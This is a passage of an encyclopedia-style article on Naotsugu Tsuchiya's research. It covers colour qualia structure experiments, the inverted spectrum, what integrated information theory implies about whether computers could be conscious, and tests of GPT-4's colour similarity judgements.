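Kawakita and colleagues themselves warn that similarity judgements might reflect what people know about colours rather than how colours look. People blind from birth have arranged colour names in roughly the same circle as sighted people, so someone can learn the relations between colours without experiencing them.

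Young children provide one test, because their use of colour words changes a great deal as they grow. Moriguchi, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children versus adults*, designed a touch-screen task that needs hardly any language. Tsuchiya was the last author. Participants saw pairs from a set of nine colours and rated them on four levels, from very similar to not at all similar. The researchers ran four experiments:

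- 123 Japanese children aged 5 to 12 and 55 adults, on computers at home
- 132 Japanese children aged 3 to 6, on smartphones
- 30 Chinese children aged 6 to 8, on smartphones
- 41 Japanese children aged 3 to 6 and 31 adults, in a laboratory.

Even the three-year-olds judged the colours much as adults did, though only about half of those who tried the task finished it with reliable answers. The Japanese and Chinese children also gave similar judgements. Judgements of a few pairs, such as red and blue, changed slightly with age. The researchers compared ratings of the same colours across ages and left newer alignment methods for later work, so the result is more relevant to language than to the inverted spectrum.

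Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, objected that the study overlooked earlier research on colour similarity judgements in children and adults, which made its approach less original. They also reproduced the apparent changes with age by adding random errors to adults' answers, with more errors for younger ages. This removes the evidence for development but leaves the main finding intact, since it makes the children's underlying judgements look even more like the adults'.

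Their remaining criticism is that the task cannot isolate the processes specific to experience. Models of basic colour signals early in the visual system can account well for similarity ratings, and a change at any stage from the eye to the cortex could alter them. Better statistics would not solve this problem. An experimenter would need to change how colours look while keeping the early signals the same, or the reverse, and see whether the ratings followed the colours' appearance or the signals.

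The worry that the judgements reflect words is easier to answer. All the participants in the 93-colour study were native English speakers, so people with typical and atypical vision had learned the same colour vocabulary, yet their judgements differed in the way expected from their colour vision. Similarly, Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper found in 1992 that colour-blind people arranged colour names in the usual circle but not the colours they saw. Words may still have some influence. *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence* (Taniguchi, Oizumi and colleagues, 2024), which Tsuchiya co-authored, proposes that language and qualia structure shape each other. If so, the influence of language on the judgements need not be contamination, because language may have changed the experience too.

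### The inverted spectrum

Suppose two people have the same colour experiences but attach them to different things, and the similarities between those experiences are the same for both people. Alignment could then expose the swap by matching one person's reds with the other's greens. A swap could go undetected only if it left every distance unchanged, as with the three equidistant colours. In the terms Johannes Kleiner (2020) uses in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, such a swap would be a symmetry of the space of colour experiences. The alignment of people with typical vision is evidence that colour experience has no such symmetry, at least when researchers pool many people's judgements.

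Pooling people's judgements can hide exceptions. If one person in twenty had inverted colours, every large group would contain a similar share of such people, and the groups would still align. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that they would need more than 4,000 judgements from each person to align individuals. The University of Tokyo promised follow-up studies of this kind when it announced the results.

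Even if two people's colour experiences matched perfectly in structure, all of one person's colours could still differ from the other's while standing in the same relations. The philosopher Keith Allen presses this point in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, where he takes the researchers to hold that the same structure means the same experiences. The researchers reject that reading in *Response to Open Review of Kawakita et al., 2023*, saying that they assume only the converse, that people with the same experiences will have the same structure. On that assumption, a mismatch is evidence of different experiences, but a match is necessary and not sufficient for identical ones.

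In 2021, Tsuchiya and Saigo had gone further, hypothesising that the essence of a colour experience lies in its relations to other colours and that it could not arise without all of them. If that is right, nobody could have a different red with all the same relations. They pointed out that no clinical report describes a patient who lost red and kept the other colours, whereas people often forget a single word. This fits their hypothesis, but it would also follow if the same groups of cells handled many colours at once. The colour experiments cannot settle the matter, because two people with matching structures would give the same judgements whether or not their reds felt the same.

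### What structure leaves out

A critic whom Tsuchiya and Saigo quote imagines Karl, an unfamiliar creature with three experiences, the first more like the second than the third. We cannot tell from this whether Karl is experiencing shades of red, shades of green or smells. Tsuchiya and Saigo reply that three experiences are far too few, and that a vast collection of relations could identify each experience. Kawakita and colleagues make a similar argument about comparisons across the senses, saying that a musical tone may resemble a certain colour but will usually resemble other sounds more.

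In *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) describe similarities between experiences and also how parts fit together within a single experience, as a patch of colour does within a visual scene. They combine the two kinds of relation using sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics for assembling local pieces into a consistent whole. This would help with Karl, because colours fill regions of a scene in a way that smells do not.

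In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Any collection with enough members can have any structure if we can choose the relation freely. For example, if we declare the "distances" between three pebbles to be 1, 4 and 5, the pebbles have the same structure as the three colours in the earlier example, but we have learned only that there are three of them. Adding more relations does not remove this problem. Kleiner has since examined it as a threat to structural accounts of consciousness.

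Specifying which relation is meant avoids this problem. The colour experiments use how similar two colours look, as judged by people whom everyone already takes to be conscious, so the comparison doesn't involve the pebbles. The problem comes up again on the physical side, because a theorist who could choose any relation among brain states after seeing the data could always find a match. IIT has an advantage here because it states in advance that the relation is causal and how to calculate it. A successful prediction of someone's qualia structure would therefore be some evidence for the theory.

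It would still be a prediction about a creature already known to have experiences. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues note that the brain can bind features such as colour and shape together without any experience of them, so finding organised information in a system is not enough to show that the system has experiences. Large language models can produce colour similarities that align with those of people with typical vision, but Kawakita and colleagues do not conclude that the models see colours.

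## Could a machine be conscious?

In public remarks since 2015, Tsuchiya has mostly asked how anyone could tell whether a machine was conscious. He is not known to have said whether he thinks current AI systems are. IIT has a much more definite implication for ordinary computers, but other people wrote the papers that work it out.

### Tsuchiya's own statements

His most direct remarks date from November 2015, when Monash University announced a project on artificial consciousness in *Studying artificial 'consciousness' could pave the way for artificial intelligence*. "There are no agreed criteria to assess whether artificial intelligence entities are conscious," he said. His team would use IIT to assess the level and content of consciousness, beginning with biological systems. He did not predict what the theory would show about machines. Researchers still have no agreed criteria; *AI and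 Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) has a chapter on ten features that are only "possibly" essential to consciousness.

In an October 2022 column, *こころの測り方* ("How to measure the mind"), Tsuchiya listed some questions that lead people into psychology and brain science, including whether animals or robots can feel anything. He wrote that questions like these had drawn him in too.

In April 2023, Tsuchiya signed *The Responsible Development of AI Agenda Needs to Include Consciousness Research*, an open letter from the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science. The signatories held that AI systems with feelings, or even human-level consciousness, were no longer science fiction, though they did not call such systems likely. They asked for more research on consciousness, including tools that work on artificial systems, and took no position on whether AI development should pause. The letter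 is a stronger statement about AI than any he has made alone, but more than a hundred people with very different theories also signed it.

Tsuchiya returned to the subject in 2025 in Consciousness Radio, his series of recorded interviews. On 31 October, Tsuchiya (2025) posted a link on Bluesky to part of a conversation with Guillaume Dumas of the University of Montreal, titled "On AI and consciousness". A month later he shared a talk by the mathematician William Marshall on separating artificial intelligence from artificial consciousness. Marshall gave it at a summer school on qualia structure and IIT that Tsuchiya had helped to organise. Neither post gives Tsuchiya's opinion. Tsuchiya also filmed discussions with students at the school. Nishimoto and Takatsuki (2025), in *AIが見る世界を理解して、人間とAIが共に生きる未来を実現したい!*, mention that one of these discussions covered why the school combined its two subjects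 and whether an experience could be timeless.

Tsuchiya may not share Marshall's conclusions, even though he works on the same theory and invited Marshall to speak. The National Diet Library's catalogue lists Tsuchiya's 2021 book on qualia with a subtitle that translates as "Beyond integrated information theory", so he may not accept everything that follows from the theory.

### A computer that imitates four units

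Graham Findlay and colleagues set out IIT's argument about computers in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025), by Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, summarises that study and proposes how to extend it. Tsuchiya did not write either paper.

The study begins with four on-off units, P, Q, R and S, that affect one another. The researchers then designed a simple computer, made of 117 units, to simulate them. It works as follows:

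1. Four data registers hold the current states of the simulated P, Q, R and S.
2. Other registers hold the program, which specifies what the four units do next from each possible state.
3. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among inputs, combines the current state with the program to find the next state.
4. A buffer holds the result until a clock lets the data registers change.

The computer takes eight updates to simulate each step. Apart from this difference in speed, the data registers go through the same sequence of states as the original four units for as long as both keep running.

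The causal structures are very different. The four original units form one integrated whole, with a high Φ for their size. The computer as a whole has no integration and splits into 24 small systems, none with a Φ above 6.

The computer's wiring keeps it from being integrated as a whole. The stored value of P can influence the stored value of Q only through shared circuits, and only when the clock allows it. Loading a different program does not remove these bottlenecks. When the researchers replaced the four units with four others that followed a different rule, the causal structure of the original changed substantially, while the computer's remained simple and much the same.

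Marshall and colleagues extend the conclusion to any computer of this design, however large and whatever it simulates. A detailed simulation of a human brain could therefore say everything the person would say without having the person's experiences. Under IIT, each of the 24 fragments should still have a trace of experience, because each has some integrated information, but that experience has nothing to do with what the computer is simulating.

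One possible objection is that the researchers analysed the computer at the wrong scale, since nobody looks for a mind in a single transistor. If we treat each data register and its supporting circuits as one large unit, and eight updates as one moment, the computer looks just like P, Q, R and S. IIT allows large units made of smaller ones, but each large unit must itself be integrated, and the groupings that would make the computer resemble the original do not meet this requirement. The answer to the objection therefore depends on a rule that comes from the theory's postulates rather than from experiments on brains. Marshall and colleagues defend the rule on the ground that a system cannot get irreducible causal power from components that lack it. A critic can reply that wholes often have properties that their parts lack.

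### What other hardware might do

IIT does not require living tissue, so the argument allows for conscious machines of another kind. Neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate some features of nervous systems, spread their processing over many units that work in parallel. They lack the central bottlenecks of the 117-unit machine. Marshall and colleagues want to program a model of a neuromorphic computer to imitate a small target system, then compare the causal structures of the two. They suggest studying quantum computers later.

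They describe three possible results. The neuromorphic machine might have almost no causal structure of its own, a rich one that resembles the target's, or a rich one unrelated to the function it was performing. If IIT is right, the machine in the third case would be conscious, but its experience would have no connection with its behaviour, so we would learn nothing about that experience by talking to it.

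Engineers can work out from a machine's design how it would respond in every possible state, so one obstacle to measuring Φ in brains does not apply to machines. The number of calculations is still a problem, and it is worse in a system without bottlenecks, because bottlenecks allow shortcuts. Marshall and colleagues propose approximations, which they would first check against exact answers on small networks. They do not trust the existing substitutes for Φ to test the theory, including Φ*, which Tsuchiya helped to develop and used in his study of seen and unseen faces.

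### The functionalist objection

A functionalist can accept every number in the 117-unit study. They show what IIT implies about a computer, but are evidence about its experience only if IIT is true. Marshall and colleagues call the belief that equal function brings equal experience "strictly an assumption". That is fair, but a functionalist can say the same about the belief that experience is causal structure.

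People who doubt that computers can be conscious often point out that a simulated storm leaves the computer dry. Functionalists reply that a simulated addition really is an addition. They disagree about whether consciousness is more like rain or arithmetic. IIT's first axiom gives its supporters a reason to think it is more like rain: an experience exists for the one who has it, whereas a computer's register represents something only because someone interprets it that way. A functionalist can answer that the registers affect what the computer does next whether or not anyone interprets them.

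Marshall and colleagues also appeal to dreams, which are vivid although the sleeper takes in little and hardly moves. Dreams are good evidence against equating consciousness with outward behaviour, but not against a functionalism concerned with inner processing, because a dreaming brain still processes a great deal.

More evidence from people would help, and Marshall and colleagues accept that confidence in what IIT implies about machines should depend on how well the theory does in healthy adults. IIT makes the unusual prediction that neurons that are silent but able to fire contribute to experience, while neurons that cannot fire do not. If a researcher disabled neurons that were going to stay silent anyway, the person's experience should therefore change. But nothing else in the brain would behave differently during that time, including the neurons that produce the person's report. Although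 the prediction separates IIT from theories based on neural activity, the purest test of it faces the same difficulty that the unfolding argument raises.

Tsuchiya has endorsed some of this reasoning in print. The 2020 reply to the unfolding argument commits him to studying a system's inner mechanisms as well as its inputs and outputs, and to accepting some implications that nobody can check. In 2025 he and 21 others, including Findlay and Marshall, published *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2025), which describes computational functionalism as the dominant approach to consciousness and as being in crisis. Tsuchiya would therefore probably not accept a machine as conscious merely because it behaved like a person. He did not write the papers that contain the calculation for the 117-unit computer and the rule about large units on which it relies.

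### The 2015 project

In 2015, Monash announced a project to build what the theory describes. Ryota Kanai, the founder of the Tokyo company Araya, led the project. According to Bright's *Creating Artificial Consciousness*, Kanai aims to create artificial consciousness with deep neural networks, integrated information and intrinsic motivation. The Japan Science and Technology Agency gave the team about $3.4 million over five years, and Tsuchiya joined from Monash.

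Under the plan, some teams would study how the brain integrates information during wakefulness, sleep and anaesthesia, while others would try to develop artificial networks with high integration. In the final stage, the researchers would look for signs of consciousness in how autonomously and flexibly a highly integrated robot behaved.

The final stage is hard to reconcile with IIT. If a machine with no integration can behave exactly like an integrated one, flexible behaviour cannot show that the robot is conscious. The experiment could still have shown whether integration helps a robot adapt. Marshall and colleagues mention that evolutionary pressure may have linked function and experience in humans. The experiment also risks measuring Φ in the wrong thing. A network diagram can have a high Φ, but if the network runs as a program on a conventional computer, IIT applies to the chip rather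 than the diagram.

Tsuchiya's group later published work that matches the biological part of the plan, such as the study of anaesthetised flies. The robot stage did not produce a test that the field accepted. In April 2023, more than seven years after the announcement, Kanai and Tsuchiya both signed the letter calling for tools to determine whether AI systems are conscious.

### Colour judgements from language models

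Tsuchiya's work on qualia structure suggests a different approach, which is to ask a machine the questions that researchers ask people. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023). Tsuchiya helped design and run the human experiments. His co-authors Genji Kawakita and Masafumi Oizumi had the idea for the comparison and analysed the data.

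The human judgements came from the 93-colour study, which included people with typical colour vision and people with red-green colour blindness. The models received each colour as a hex code, a string of six characters that gives its amounts of red, green and blue. The researchers told the models that people had described pairs of colours by these codes, and asked them to rate how dissimilar each pair was from 0 to 7, without an explanation. Each model rated the full set of pairs five times, and the researchers averaged the results.

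They then applied unsupervised alignment to the ratings and included two standard measures of colour distance for comparison. RGB distance uses the amounts of red, green and blue directly, and LAB distance is meant to reflect how different two colours look. The table shows how each compared with the average judgements of people with typical vision.

| Source of the distances | Correlation | Colours matched to themselves (%) |
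|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8 |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3 |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5.4 |
| Chance | – | 1.1 |

GPT-4's judgements matched 85 of the 93 colours correctly. The LAB formula had nearly as high a correlation but matched only four, so GPT-4 was not simply applying one of these formulas to the codes. Kawakita and colleagues attribute its success to something it learned from text, or from text and images. A version of GPT-4 that saw patches of colour instead of codes did slightly worse.

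GPT-4's score is higher than the 51 per cent at which groups of people with typical vision matched one another in the later human study, but the two scores are not directly comparable. The human groups had 128 members each, while the comparison with GPT-4 used the average of all 426 people with typical vision, which contains less random error. The researchers also prepared the distances differently in the two studies.

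The result applies to two models from 2023, and far more capable models have since replaced them. It may also depend on language, because the participants came from an English-speaking region and the models were probably trained mostly on English text.

If a newer model matched all 93 colours, we would still need evidence that it has experiences at all before concluding that it sees colours as people do. We would also need to know that its ratings came from those experiences rather than from what people have written about colour. A list of 4,371 stored numbers, one for each pair, would pass the alignment test just as well. Even if the model did have colour experiences, Tsuchiya and Saigo's hypothesis that the relations between experiences determine what each one is like would also have to be true.

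The colour-blind participants' judgements matched those of people with typical vision on seven colours and matched GPT-4's on just one. If alignment with typical human judgements were a test of colour experience, GPT-4 would pass, but the 257 colour-blind participants would fail even though they see colours.

Kawakita and colleagues ask only how accurately a model can infer human perception, and they say it remains unclear whether GPT-4 represents colours internally as people do. They would have compared the model's internal representations directly to find out, but did not have access to them in January 2024. Such a comparison would rule out the stored list as an explanation, but would not settle whether any experience accompanies the representations.

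### Building qualia structures into robots

A later plan concerns representations. It appears in *クオリア構造学*, a poster about the Qualia Structure project from Tsuchiya's Japanese institute, ATR, with Tsuchiya as the contact. One of the project's aims is to implement qualia structures in robots and AI systems that can communicate. The stated purpose is to understand qualia structures by making them, although the aim sounds like a plan for conscious robots.

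Taniguchi and colleagues explain the reasoning in their 2024 paper, which is a proposal rather than an experiment. They propose that people's experiences of the world shape the language that develops among them, and that the language then shapes how they perceive. There is evidence from colour that language affects perception. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and Jonathan Winawer and colleagues found in 2007 that Russian speakers were faster than English speakers at telling these shades apart.

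Taniguchi and colleagues propose using naming games to let artificial agents develop a language, because researchers can't rerun the history of a human language to see how it changed experience. In each round, two agents attend to the same object and one proposes a name. The other accepts or rejects it depending on how well the name fits its own internal representation. After many rounds the agents share a vocabulary, and researchers can check whether their representations have also grown more alike. They can then change the language or the agents' senses and run the game again.

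Taniguchi and colleagues assume that a change in the structure of a model's representations may indicate a change in qualia structure. They call this a working assumption and admit that the relationship is probably indirect, since large changes in the brain do not always bring straightforward changes in experience. They also set aside the question of why there is any experience at all. Their robots would therefore serve as models of how human experience becomes organised. Under IIT, a robot that ran on conventional chips could have colour representations arranged exactly like a person's and still have no visual experience.

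*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) has since used the same method of building groups of agents and seeing what structure appears in their communication. Taniguchi and colleagues can use language models trained on human data, because they want to know how far a model's structure matches a person's. But such training is a drawback for anyone looking for signs of consciousness in the machine itself, since a model trained on people's descriptions of their experiences can repeat them. Tsuchiya's own part of the work is still under way, and his researchmap entry lists grants for it until March 2028.
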